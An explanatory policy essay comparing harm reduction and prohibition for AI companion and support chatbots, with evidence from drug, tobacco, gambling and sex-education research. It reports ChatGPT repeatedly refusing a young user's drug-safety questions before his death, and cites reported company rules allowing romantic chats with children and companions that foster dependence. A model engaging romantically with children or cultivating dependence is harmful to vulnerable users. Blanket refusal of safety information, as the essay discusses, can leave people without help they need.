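# Harm reduction versus prohibition as frameworks for governing risky AI use

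## What harm reduction and prohibition mean, and which AI uses are at issue

Harm reduction and prohibition are two approaches to governing risky behaviour. Harm reduction means lowering the damage the behaviour does without requiring people to stop. Prohibition means banning the supply or use of a product, for everyone or for a group such as minors. The two have competed for decades in policy on drugs, gambling and sex. Governments, technology companies and the designers of AI models now face a similar choice over chatbots that people turn to for love, comfort or help in a crisis.

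A third term, the abstinence approach, refers to advice, teaching or treatment whose only accepted goal is avoiding the activity completely. It often accompanies prohibition but does not depend on it. A clinic that treats drinkers only if they give up alcohol takes an abstinence approach, even where alcohol is legal.

In drug policy, the usual reference point is the International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2010), which concerns people "unable or unwilling to stop". Under this approach, they do not have to stop, or promise to stop, before getting help. The association describes harm reduction as a complement to efforts to lower drug use. It places goals on a scale, with keeping people alive as the most urgent and abstinence at the far end, desirable but hard to reach.

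*The Psychology of Harm Reduction* (1997), a reprint from the American research institute RAND, contrasts harm reduction with "prevalence reduction", the aim of having fewer people use drugs. Supporters of prevalence reduction judge a policy by the number of users, while supporters of harm reduction judge it by total harm (the number of users, times the amount each uses, times the harm per unit of use). Supporters of harm reduction would therefore call a policy a success if total harm fell while the number of users stayed the same.

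### Where harm reduction came from

Some doctors prescribed narcotics to addicted patients long before the modern harm reduction movement. In 1926, Britain's Rolleston Committee, a group of prominent physicians, endorsed the practice for certain cases, to reduce the harm of patients' drug use and help them lead useful lives. The modern movement took shape in the 1980s, when HIV began to spread among people who shared needles.

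*Harm Reduction* (Marlatt, 1996) traces one strand of the approach to the Netherlands. In 1980 drug users in Rotterdam founded the Junkiebond, a kind of trade union for people on hard drugs, and pressure from its members led to Amsterdam's first needle exchange in 1984. The city health service delivered clean syringes once a week, and the Junkiebond handed them out and collected the used ones. The exchange grew from 100,000 needles and syringes in 1985 to 720,000 in 1988. Mobile vans also supplied condoms, clean syringes and methadone, an opioid that patients swallow instead of injecting heroin. The syringe counts show that users wanted the service, but not that it prevented infections.

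Marlatt, a psychologist at the University of Washington, presented harm reduction as an alternative to two older models. Under the moral model, drug use is wrong, so the state punishes users and sellers and tries to cut off supply. Under the disease model, addiction is an illness, and clinicians try to remove the patient's desire for the drug. Marlatt observed that total abstinence is the only acceptable outcome under both models. Most American treatment programmes of the time refused people who were still using drugs. Marlatt proposed ranking behaviour from more to less harmful and counting any step down as progress. Marlatt's paper is partly advocacy. Much of it reports on a conference on drug policy reform, and Marlatt argues more from history and principle than from measured outcomes.

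### Tobacco, slot machines and sex education

A single law can combine prohibition and harm reduction. Britain made it illegal in April 2026 to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the UK government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026). For that generation, the rule is a lifelong prohibition. The country's 5.3 million smokers, by contrast, get help with quitting and continued access to vapes, which deliver nicotine without burning tobacco. The act also bans vape advertising and gives ministers powers over packaging that appeals to children.

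For online slot machines, the British government chose a binding limit, a cap on use that the user cannot switch off. The Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance* sets the maximum stake at £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24, in force since spring 2025. A prohibition would have removed the games, and an abstinence approach would have left them alone and urged players to quit. In its *Government response to consultation on proposals for the introduction of a maximum stake limit* (2024), the UK's culture department (DCMS) expected a cap to reduce the risk of harm with little disruption to the majority of gamblers, who come to no harm. Respondents had also raised the risk of displacement, which is the movement of users to another supplier or product when one closes to them, in this case to the illegal online market.

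Players can still lose large sums under the cap. Spins can be as short as 2.5 seconds, so a player at the £5 limit can stake £120 a minute, and DCMS itself warned against treating the limit as a safe level. The department also requires operators that cannot tell younger customers from older ones to apply the £2 limit to everyone.

Sex education in the United States includes an example of an abstinence approach without a ban. Federal law, in the 2020 text published by the Social Security Administration, funds teaching that focuses "exclusively on sexual risk avoidance", which it defines as voluntarily refraining from sexual activity. Teachers may discuss contraception if the information is accurate and complete, but may not demonstrate contraceptives or hand them out. ACF's *Title V State Sexual Risk Avoidance Education*, a fact sheet from the federal agency in charge, lists "returning to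 a lifestyle without sex" among the programme's goals, so teenagers who have already had sex get the same message as those who have not. A separate federal programme, described in the Social Security Administration's *Personal Responsibility Education*, teaches both abstinence and contraception.

China has extended its separate treatment of minors and adults to AI. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported rules that bar companies from offering virtual relatives or romantic partners to anyone under 18, while encouraging AI companionship for the elderly. Providers also have duties concerning emotional dependency and addiction, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

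Treating AI companions as a public health problem can support prohibition as well as harm reduction. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, uses a public health approach to defend bans for children. Bernstein's model is the regulation of medicines, which requires a company to prove that a product is safe before selling it. On this view, a ban on companion bots for minors works like a recall, taking the product off the market until its maker has redesigned it. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, rejects blanket bans as a failed approach borrowed from social media policy and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

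Bernstein's distinction has some merit, because a ban that ends when a product meets a standard gives its maker a reason to lower the harm per use. While it lasts, though, the ban is still a prohibition, and it is also a cut-off, since it takes the product away from children who already depend on it.

### The uses of AI at issue

The choice between harm reduction and prohibition arises for four uses of AI: companionship and romance, emotional support in place of therapy, conversation during a suicidal or delusional crisis, and questions about drugs or self-harm.

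A companion chatbot is an AI system built or used for a continuing personal relationship. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define a companion by the companionship it provides, whatever its designer intended, so the category includes ChatGPT and Claude as well as dedicated apps such as Replika. *Tool or Companion?*, a review that draws on psychiatry and network science, cites some evidence that such systems relieve loneliness and improve mood in the short term, but also reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm.

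People also bring chatbots the problems they might otherwise take to a therapist. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) attributes this partly to a shortage of mental health care, and says general-purpose chatbots have become mental health resources by default, mostly without clinical validation. The danger is more immediate in a crisis, when a chatbot may affirm a delusion or miss the point at which a user moves from thinking about suicide to planning it. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found no earlier benchmark that tested companion apps and general assistants in the same conversations. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a rule aimed at one kind of product would cover the more dangerous one.

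Asking about drugs is the AI use closest to traditional harm reduction. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes Sam Nelson, a Californian who at 18 asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a plant-based drug, would produce a strong high, and wrote that he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT declined to answer and suggested a health professional. Over the next 18 months, Nelson used it for help with computer trouble, psychology homework, anxiety and depression, and kept asking about drugs. He died in May 2025 with kratom, alcohol and the sedative Xanax in his system.

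Nelson's mixture of purposes complicates any law that forbids a type of product. Unlike cigarettes, which have one main use, a chatbot may help with an essay and a panic attack in the same evening. *Digital Companionship* (2025) likewise treats emotional support, creative work and productivity as uses that naturally occur together. In its *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), the Virginia Division of Legislative Services found that documented emotional harms, among adults and minors alike, generally involved romance or mental health support, and saw little sense in a policy that separates "AI companions" from other chatbots. A ban on apps sold as companions would miss much of the risky use, while banning every system that someone might use as a companion would also block many other uses.

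Advice to users can also mix harm reduction with abstinence. Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* offers students "AI harm reduction tips". Some fit that label, such as limiting time with AI and telling a therapist about using it. Others advise abstinence, recommending against AI for emotional support and calling it inappropriate for discussing suicidal thoughts. The tips include little about how to make those discussions safer for students who have them with AI anyway.

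### People who might start and people who already rely on AI

A rule that suits someone who has never used a companion chatbot may hurt someone who talks to one every night. A ban prevents new users from developing emotional reliance, meaning regular dependence on an AI system for comfort, company or help in distress, though they also miss any benefit the chatbot would have brought. For people who are already reliant, the same ban removes a source of support. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* cites research in which users grew as attached to AI companions as to people and reported significant distress when the AI's behaviour changed. Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to "product sunsetting", when a maker closes its service, among the harmful traits of AI companions, though they present their account of its effects as hypotheses to test.

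Marlatt quotes the Harm Reduction Coalition's rule of thumb that one should not take away a person's main way of coping before others are in place. That may support withdrawing access gradually, or letting existing users continue while barring new ones.

The British tobacco law is close to the second approach, but it sorts people by date of birth rather than dependence, so its lifetime ban covers a 17-year-old who already smokes but not a 40-year-old who has never smoked. England's Children's Commissioner welcomed the law and asked for support for children already using nicotine. Age would be an even rougher guide to dependence on AI. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that about half of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month. Many of them will not be dependent, but a ban on minors would now come after many had already started.

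### Law, company rules and the model's answers

Three groups choose between harm reduction and prohibition. Legislators and regulators decide which products companies may supply, and to whom. Companies decide who may open an account, which characters to offer and how to handle long sessions. Model designers shape how the system responds to a particular message from a particular person.

Prohibition takes different forms in law, company policy and conversation. A law can close a whole market to minors. A company can withdraw a romantic character, which cuts off its regular users. The nearest equivalent in a conversation is refusal, where the model declines to answer or continue, with or without referring the user elsewhere. Refusal is by far the weakest of these barriers, because the user can rephrase the question or come back the next day, as Nelson did. Harm reduction in a conversation means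 giving an answer that lowers the danger for someone who may go ahead anyway, such as a clear warning about a drug combination and the signs of an overdose.

A decision at one level can undo or precede a decision at another. Knox and colleagues cite press reporting that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" exchanges with children. A designer who wanted the model to decline such exchanges would have been working against company policy. A company may also bar minors from an app well before any law requires it.

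### What each kind of study can show

Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing the actual world with two others, one without the AI companion and one in which its makers designed it more responsibly. The first comparison is relevant to prohibition and the second to harm reduction. Neither fully describes what happens after a real ban, when some users give up the product and others find a substitute. Measuring those effects requires several kinds of studies.

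In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or a comparison group, so the groups should be alike in everything else. If outcomes then differ by more than chance would produce, that is good evidence that the treatment caused the difference. Trials suit treatments that researchers can give to some people and not others, such as a class, a medicine or a version of a chatbot. However, they are often short, and researchers cannot randomly assign individuals to a national ban.

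In a natural experiment, researchers study a change they did not control, such as a new law. They can estimate the effect of an actual ban, including any displacement, by comparing places or age groups that the law covers with others that it does not. Other changes that happen at the same time can distort the estimate.

In a cohort study, researchers follow a group of people over months or years and compare those who had some experience, such as losing a prescription, with those who did not. A large study can reveal rare outcomes, including deaths, that a small trial would miss. But the groups may have differed from the start, for example because doctors stopped prescribing to the patients already in most danger. Simpler observational data have the same problem. DCMS found that high-risk gamblers were over-represented among people who placed large stakes, but could not tell why from the operators'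 data.

A case report describes what happened to one person or a few people. It can establish that a harm is possible and suggest how it came about, sometimes before anyone plans a larger study. It cannot show how common the harm is. It also has no comparison group, so Nelson's case cannot show what he would have taken if ChatGPT had kept refusing.

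## Theory: when a ban or a safer product lowers total harm

### Three ways to lower total harm

The contrast between reducing the number of users and reducing harm comes from Robert MacCoun, a professor of law and public policy at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), he added a third option for governments, which is to reduce how much each person engages in a risky activity. For companion chatbots, an age limit aims to reduce the number of users, a daily cap aims to reduce how much each person uses them, and better answers to suicidal messages aim to make each use less harmful.

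MacCoun (2012), in *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction*, calculated total harm by multiplying the number of users, the amount each uses and the harm per use, then adding the results across types of harm, such as illness and danger to the public. Halving any one of the three terms halves the total if the other two stay the same, but often they change. A ban may reduce the number of users but make each use more dangerous. Teaching problem drinkers to drink less may discourage them from quitting. A safer product may attract new users or encourage heavier use.

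The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter by an American expert committee on tobacco, describes three ways in which a safer product can add users: people who had stayed away start, people who would have quit continue, and people who had quit return. The committee also counted harms from control itself, including spending on enforcement and a more intrusive state. It noted that a policy aimed purely at abstinence might lower total harm more than any other.

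### Why a safer product might raise total harm

Opponents of harm reduction often argue that it "sends the wrong message". If the state hands out clean needles or condoms, people may conclude that the activity is acceptable. Kleinig (2008), in *The Ethics of Harm Reduction*, quotes George W. Bush, who opposed needle exchange as a presidential candidate in 2000, saying that children deserve "a clear, unmixed message" about right and wrong choices.

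The objection contains a prediction, that more people will take drugs, and a moral judgement about what the state should say. Evidence can settle only the prediction. The National Academies committee cited an earlier review that found no credible evidence of increased drug use among people who used needle exchanges, though it considered the evidence on new users weaker.

MacCoun proposed three questions to separate predictions about harm from moral judgements. Would an opponent of needle exchange still object if it reduced total harm? Would they object if it also caused no increase in drug use? Would they object to a drug that was completely harmless? If someone answers yes to all three, no study of needle exchange could remove their objection.

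MacCoun's surveys suggest that such objections are common for some activities. Among 1,050 Californian adults, 86% of those asked about skateboarding favoured building safer parks, but 50% of those asked about heroin favoured providing clean needles. In a second survey, people who called an activity immoral, disgusting, irresponsible or dangerous were more likely to prefer stopping it to making it safer, and disgust was the best predictor. The statistical model explained only about a third of the variation in views, and three-quarters of eligible households did not take part.

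In later surveys of more than 1,000 Americans, researchers writing in Scientific American found that some people condemn an activity because of the harm it causes, and that making it safer can make it more acceptable to them. This helps supporters of harm reduction who want public backing, but it also gives some support to the "wrong message" objection, since a safer activity may lose some of its stigma.

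Risk compensation occurs when people take more risks because they feel protected, even if their moral attitudes don't change. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on drugs that prevent HIV infection, says later work proved Peltzman's results wrong. According to the National Academies committee, drivers of safer cars do speed more, but deaths and injuries still fall overall. One study it cites found that airbags reduced deaths by 14% to 26%, while deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car rose.

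*Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020), an article in the medical journal BMJ, accepts that individuals compensate; for example, a cyclist may put on a helmet to ride fast. But it cites systematic reviews of helmets, HIV prevention drugs and the HPV vaccine that found no general increase in risky behaviour, and concludes that risk compensation theory should be abandoned.

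Cigarettes are a reason not to dismiss the theory of risk compensation. The National Academies committee reported that light and filter cigarettes led more people to smoke and raised average daily consumption. Manufacturers had promoted these products as safer, whereas drivers barely notice many road safety measures. The committee quotes a traffic researcher who found no measurable change in behaviour when safety measures were largely invisible to the user. By analogy, improving a chatbot's answers to suicidal users without publicising the change should carry little risk of compensation, while advertising an app as "safe for teenagers" would carry more.

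A safer product can also fail to lower total harm because it is itself addictive. In *Harm Reduction: When Does It Improve Health, and When Does It Backfire?*, the economists Cawley and Dragone (2023) use a model in which each use adds to a stock of past use, and a larger stock makes the next use more rewarding. A substitute such as a vape adds to the same stock as cigarettes, so it may increase the desire for cigarettes as well as replace them.

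The outcome for an existing user who takes up the substitute depends on how its addictiveness, *a*, compares with two thresholds, a lower one, *L*, and a higher one, *H*:

- If *a* is below *L*, the person uses less of the original product and suffers less harm to health.
- If *a* is between *L* and *H*, the person uses less of the original product, but the harm from both products together rises.
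- If *a* is above *H*, both use of the original product and harm rise.

The upper threshold is higher when the two products are closer substitutes, which makes the worst outcome less likely. Taking up the substitute always adds harm for people who previously used neither product. Someone who eventually quits the original product can use more of it at first, so an early evaluation could make a policy that later succeeds look like a failure.

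These theoretical results concern drugs and nicotine, but they suggest a test for a redesigned companion chatbot. Gentler conversations may not lower total harm if users find the new version just as hard to leave.

### Why a ban might raise total harm

Displacement is the main theoretical objection to bans. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) describes proposals to outlaw xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix with the opioid fentanyl. Edward Sisco, a government chemist who analyses street drugs, warned that suppliers might switch to another sedative.

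A ban can lower total harm even if some users switch to substitutes, because others stop and the substitutes may be less harmful. The National Academies committee acknowledged that strict drug laws can cause overdoses by leaving users with drugs of unknown purity. It added that the same laws reduce use by raising prices and limiting access, so they might still produce the lowest total harm. At the time, researchers had not settled this question with data.

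The "iron law of prohibition" is a stronger claim about what replaces a banned product. The economist Richard Cowan stated it in a 1986 essay: "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become." The reasoning is that smugglers prefer goods that fit many doses into a small space. During America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s, drinkers moved from beer and wine to spirits. The public health scholars Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis argued in 2017 that similar pressure had moved opioid users from prescription painkillers to heroin, and then to fentanyl.

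Critics told Undark that potency also rises without a ban. Keith Humphreys, a Stanford psychiatry professor, pointed to legal cannabis, which has become much stronger because strong products make money. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that smuggled fentanyl pills weighed about 120 milligrams but contained only about two milligrams of fentanyl. If traffickers had been desperate to save space, they would have pressed the pills after crossing the border. Beletsky himself has called the iron law of prohibition a useful rule of thumb but "not an ironclad law".

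The recent fall in American overdose deaths is another difficulty for the iron law. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in Science in 2026, reports that deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and that the annual rate of fentanyl deaths fell by more than a third by the end of 2024. It proposes that a supply disruption, possibly caused by Chinese government action, was a major cause. Some of the researchers note in a University of Maryland summary that fentanyl powder became less pure as deaths fell, the opposite of what the iron law predicts. Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026) reports that they also concluded that controlling supply need not involve mass arrests of street dealers.

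Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* lists other proposed explanations for the fall in deaths, including harm reduction services and the earlier deaths of many people at highest risk. Either could have contributed, but neither readily explains why the powder became weaker. The episode at least shows that scarcity can make an illegal drug weaker.

The iron law of prohibition, which holds that bans favor more potent drugs because they are less bulky to smuggle, transfers poorly to AI because software has no physical bulk. A more plausible danger is that a ban moves users to a service that lacks safeguards and whose operator ignores the law.

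### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a companion chatbot causes a total harm of 1 before any policy. After a ban, a share *s* of its users moves to another service that is *m* times as harmful. The rest stop, but they lose comfort or company, a loss worth a fraction *w* of the old harm. Total harm is then:

*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *w*

If 20% of users move, the new service is four times as harmful as the old one, and each of the other users loses 0.1, total harm is 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.88, so the ban reduces it by 12%. The ban no longer reduces total harm once the new service is 4.6 times as harmful.

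Now suppose the company instead makes the chatbot safer. Harm per use falls by a fraction *r*, while total use grows by a fraction *g* because the product seems less risky. Total harm becomes:

(1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*)

If harm per use halves and use grows by 30%, total harm falls to 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 of its original level. Use would have to double before the safer product did as much harm as the old one.

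Small changes in the assumptions can reverse either result:

| Policy | Invented assumptions | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 20% move to a service 4 times as harmful; the others lose 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Ban with a worse substitute | 20% move to a service 5 times as harmful; the others lose 0.1 | 1.08 |
| Ban with a greater loss | 20% move to a service 4 times as harmful; the others lose 0.3 | 1.04 |
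| Safer product | Harm per use falls 50%; use grows 30% | 0.65 |
| Safer product with a weak safeguard | Harm per use falls 20%; use grows 30% | 1.04 |

A ban can help one group and hurt another. Among people who have not yet started using the chatbot, perhaps only 5% would seek out the worse service, and the rest would lose nothing. Harm in that group would fall to 0.2 of its level without the ban. People who already rely on the chatbot may be closer to the third row of the table, where the ban increases harm.

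The example also treats all users as equally at risk. If the users who move were already suffering the most, *s* should be their share of the old harm, which could be much more than 20%. And the example leaves out any benefit to a safer chatbot's additional users.

### The moral arguments

Some people would reject the policy with less total harm on moral grounds, such as respect for choice. Nicholls's *Liberal moralities and drug policy reform* examines "negative" freedom, usually understood as freedom from interference, and "positive" freedom, the ability to direct one's own life. A ban on companion chatbots reduces an adult's negative freedom, but its supporters could reply that someone who cannot stop using a chatbot has already lost some positive freedom.

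Weinstock (2020), in *Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction*, separates two justifications for harm reduction. The "technocratic" one rests on a state's inability to enforce certain bans, and the "deliberative" one on reasonable disagreement about the activity. Reliable age checks would weaken the technocratic case against banning companion chatbots for minors, but would not settle disagreement over whether an adult's romance with a chatbot is wrong.

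Arguments based on personal choice are weaker for children. The National Academies committee observed that society usually gives extra weight to children's welfare because they have little ability to protect their own interests. That can justify forbidding companies to sell children a product that adults may buy, but it does not show that a ban will protect the children who get around it.

Omar Abdulcadir, an Italian gynaecologist, proposed a largely symbolic alternative to female genital cutting, a small piercing under anaesthetic that would draw a drop or two of blood. Opponents said it would tacitly approve the practice. MacCoun surveyed 58 public policy students at Berkeley, most of them probably liberal. Those asked about heroin preferred needle exchange to efforts to stop drug use, but those asked about genital cutting preferred efforts to stop the practice to offering the milder version.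 Liberals, like conservatives, can therefore be uncomfortable with harm reduction, even when the safer option would spare a child serious injury.

A related worry is complicity. Cato Unbound's *There’s a lot of agreement around harm reduction* (2019) describes the view that taking drugs is wrong, so anyone who makes it safer helps people do wrong. The essay calls this view catastrophically mistaken, but urges supporters of harm reduction to answer it directly instead of repeating that their methods are evidence-based. The charge has more force against an AI company than against a needle exchange, because the company supplies the AI companion and profits from it, while the exchange does not sell heroin.

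Laws also express a society's judgement. *Harm reduction and decriminalization in the United States* (1996) argues that harm reduction has a serious drawback because it undermines social disapproval of drug use. On this view, a ban can be worth having even if many people break it. The counterargument is that a law that expresses disapproval can leave people in danger.

Kleinig argues that deciding what counts as harm is a moral judgement, so harm reduction takes a moral position even though its supporters sometimes claim it doesn't. Some people count the loss of parental authority as a harm of giving condoms to teenagers. Others think criminalising drug use does more harm than the drugs. A similar dispute arises over AI, where some would see a lonely person's love for a chatbot as a harm in itself, and others would look only at its effects on the person's life.

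### When lessons from public health apply to AI

Evidence that a drug ban backfired applies to AI only if users can easily switch to something worse. A teenager who loses a companion app might turn to one with fewer safeguards, or to a general-purpose assistant, a friend or nobody. In the worked example, *m* could be well above 1 for some of these and below 1 for others.

Evidence that a safer product worked elsewhere applies to AI only if designers can separate the harm from the use. A clean needle removes the danger of catching HIV from a shared one, even if the person keeps injecting. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) proposes a comparable separation for AI companions, distinguishing emotional reliance, overreliance and the harm that may follow. It describes overreliance as reliance that is increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy.

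If that distinction holds in practice, designers could discourage overreliance without taking away ordinary comfort. Knox and colleagues recommend companions that are not needy and that reassure users that being offline causes the companion no distress. Overreliance and comfort may be harder to separate in romance, where exclusivity can be part of the appeal. *Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts, found that signs of behavioural addiction varied with the companion's role, and it suggests stricter rules for high-risk roles such as romantic partner. People who post about their companions may not be typical users, so the study is better evidence that these signs vary by role than of how common addiction is.

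Comparing a ban with a safer product also requires a way to measure harm. Health services can count HIV infections, but even in drug policy the National Academies committee found it hard to combine infections, crime and damage to families into one total. It warned that analysts may have treated some harms as zero because they had no data. The same could happen with chatbots if regulators counted suicides but couldn't measure the friendships that users gradually abandoned.

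Finally, the supplier should not profit from heavy use. A cigarette company earns more when its customers smoke more, whereas a health service earns nothing when its clients inject more often. The committee wanted especially strong proof for cigarettes sold as less harmful, partly because the industry had misled smokers about light cigarettes. It considered wrongly accepting such a product worse than wrongly rejecting one. Critics of "responsible gambling" programmes point to similar conflicts of interest. Chatbot companies' incentives may vary, since a company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for every extra message but still gains from users who feel unable to cancel.

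AI also differs from drugs in that a company can alter a chatbot for all its users overnight, so a safeguard can reach people who would never visit a clinic. The company can reverse a safeguard that fails. The committee feared that a failed harm reduction measure could do lasting damage, such as leaving more people addicted. But the same control over the product lets a company cut users off without warning. Knox and colleagues recommend preserving users' shared history with a companion through upgrades, and not making older versions worse to push people towards new ones.

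Unlike a cigarette, a chatbot can respond to a user's distress by suggesting a crisis line or encouraging them to call a friend. Banning it removes both a source of danger and a chance to help, but leaving it available means relying for that help on the system that may have deepened the user's dependence.

### Red lines and blanket bans

These differences have not produced agreement about minors. In *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, a set of letters in Issues in Science and Technology, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy calls for "red lines", or categorical limits on what companies may build and release. The founder blames the harms on commercial incentives and on how the products work, and so does not expect companies to fix them one by one. The founder also argues that a system becomes harder to correct when its output has no fixed bounds and its maker optimises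 it to hold users' attention. The letter's conclusion is that, because adolescents are especially easy to manipulate, only a ban would reliably remove the risk to them.

That conclusion sets a demanding standard for safeguards, and a ban might not meet it either, because some minors would find other services, as the worked example allows. The argument about incentives is stronger, because a company that profits from dependence has reason to choose safeguards that don't reduce it.

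In the same set of letters, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain and a colleague argue that blocking teenagers' access to chatbots also does harm, because teenagers lose the benefits and policymakers concentrate on keeping them out instead of improving chatbots. Bernstein's recall model partly addresses the second point, but teenagers would still lose the benefits in the meantime.

Ambrose's proposed alternatives to a ban include a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's, so that apps can block adult content without checking every user's age. Ambrose also favours rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide. The parental setting would do less for children whose parents do not know about the chatbot or do not use the controls.

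Zittrain and a colleague suggest a compromise between a ban and open access. They worry that a chatbot can shift from tutor to friend to therapist without telling the user. They propose that a minor choose a role at the start of each conversation and that the chatbot be required to keep to it. Companies could then switch off the companion role for users below a certain age and leave the tutor available. Companies would still have to decide what the tutor should do when a student mentions suicide.

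## Randomised trials on drugs, sex education and gambling

Researchers have compared harm reduction directly with abstinence approaches in drug treatment and sex education. In gambling, they have mostly tested messages and spending limits that customers are free to ignore.

### Maintenance or detoxification for heroin users

Maintenance treatment gives people who depend on heroin a regular dose of a legal opioid, usually methadone or buprenorphine, for months or years. Patients still depend on an opioid, but they no longer need to inject a street drug of unknown strength. Detoxification aims for abstinence and takes people off opioids within days or weeks.

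Before 2005, official hostility to methadone limited Sweden's maintenance programmes to 800 patients, according to *Buprenorphine maintenance program with contracted work/education*. To qualify for methadone, patients needed at least four years of documented heroin use and three failed attempts at abstinence-based treatment. In *1-year retention and social function after buprenorphine-assisted relapse prevention treatment*, Kakko and colleagues (2003) recruited 40 people who had come to a Stockholm clinic for help with heroin withdrawal. They had depended on opioids for at least a year but did not qualify for methadone.

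Half the patients received 16 mg of buprenorphine a day for 12 months. The other half received tapering doses for six days and then a placebo. Neither the patients nor the clinicians knew who was taking what. All the patients attended group therapy and weekly counselling, and gave urine samples three times a week. After a year, 75% of the buprenorphine group were still in treatment, compared with none of the placebo group.

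Counselling cannot explain the difference, because both groups received it. With only 40 patients, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but even at the low end of the researchers' estimate, the buprenorphine group was more than seven times as likely to stay in treatment. Patients can stay in treatment without getting better. About three-quarters of urine tests from those who stayed were free of illicit drugs, but by then no placebo patients were left for comparison. BioWorld, a trade publication, reported deaths in the placebo group and none in the buprenorphine group, but comparing death rates reliably would take far larger studies. The trial tested a very fast taper, so it doesn't show whether a slower one would have worked better.

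Larger numbers come from *Buprenorphine Maintenance Versus Placebo or Methadone Maintenance for Opioid Dependence* (Mattick, Breen and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane. It covered 31 trials with 5,430 participants. Buprenorphine kept more people in treatment than a placebo at any dose above 2 mg, but it reduced illicit opioid use only at 16 mg or more. A low dose can therefore keep patients coming to a clinic without reducing their heroin use much. Methadone kept more people in treatment than buprenorphine when doctors adjusted doses to the patient, as they usually do, but Mattick and colleagues found the two drugs equally good at suppressing illicit use.

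In a Malaysian trial, Richard Schottenfeld of Yale University and colleagues assigned 126 heroin-dependent patients who had completed detoxification to 24 weeks of buprenorphine, naltrexone or a placebo, all with counselling. Buprenorphine was the harm reduction treatment. Naltrexone is designed to support abstinence by blocking the effects of opioids, so heroin no longer produces a high. HealthDay reported that patients on buprenorphine stayed in treatment longer, went longer before relapsing and were better at staying off heroin. Naltrexone did no better than the placebo on any outcome. In this trial, the harm reduction treatment did more to stop heroin use, which was the goal of the abstinence approach.

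Drug injection and other behaviour that spreads HIV fell in all three groups of the Malaysian trial, including the placebo group. A clinic that only measured its patients before and after naltrexone treatment might have credited the drug with an improvement that would have happened without it.

Some people go on injecting street heroin even while taking methadone. Clinics in several countries have therefore prescribed heroin itself, which patients inject under supervision. Injecting at the clinic avoids the dangers of dirty needles, unknown doses and being alone. In the North American Opiate Medication Initiative, a Canadian trial published in 2009, researchers compared this with oral methadone in 226 long-term users whom earlier treatment, including methadone, had not helped. After a year, 88% of the heroin group had stayed in treatment, against 54% of the methadone group. Illicit drug use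 or other illegal activity fell in 67% of the heroin group and 48% of the methadone group. Ten patients overdosed on the supervised heroin and six had seizures, but staff were there to treat them.

### Abstinence lessons in American schools

American sex education provides a much larger test of the abstinence approach, on children who mostly had not yet had sex. In 1997 Congress authorised an evaluation of the abstinence programmes it had begun to fund. These taught that sex belongs within marriage and that sex outside it is likely to cause psychological and physical harm.

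*Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*, from ASPE, the US health department's policy research office, evaluates programmes in Virginia, Florida, Wisconsin and Mississippi. All four involved more than 50 hours of contact. The evaluators randomly assigned young people to a place in a programme or to a control group that received whatever lessons the school already offered. They surveyed 2,057 of them four to six years later, at an average age of about 16 and a half.

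About half of each group had never had sex. Among the rest, the average age at first sex was 14.9 in both groups, and the two groups reported similar numbers of partners. In each group, 4% had had sex in the past year without ever using a condom, and another 17% had used one only some of the time. The programmes neither delayed sex, as supporters had expected, nor led to more unprotected sex, as critics had feared.

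The lessons changed some beliefs. In the programme group, 21% thought condoms never prevent HIV, compared with 17% of the control group. For chlamydia and gonorrhoea, the figures were 20% and 14%. But programme pupils were slightly better at recognising sexually transmitted diseases, and more of them knew that contraceptive pills do not protect against HIV. By the pupils' mid-teens, the doubts about condoms had not reduced condom use.

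The long follow-up would have missed any delay that wore off by the age of 15. Some children had enrolled as early as the third grade, at about eight years old, and had finished the programme years before the survey. The evaluators also did not compare abstinence teaching with a standard course on contraception, since the control pupils' lessons varied from district to district.

Underhill, Operario and Montgomery (2007) found much the same in *Abstinence-only programs for preventing HIV infection in high-income countries*, a Cochrane review of 13 trials with 15,940 young Americans. The programmes had no consistent effect on when participants first had sex, how often they had it, how many partners they had or whether they used condoms. One trial found less sex two months after the programme. Another found more pregnancies and infections in the abstinence group, but it had lost many participants,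 and other trials did not find the same harm. Nearly all the results depended on what teenagers were willing to report about their sex lives.

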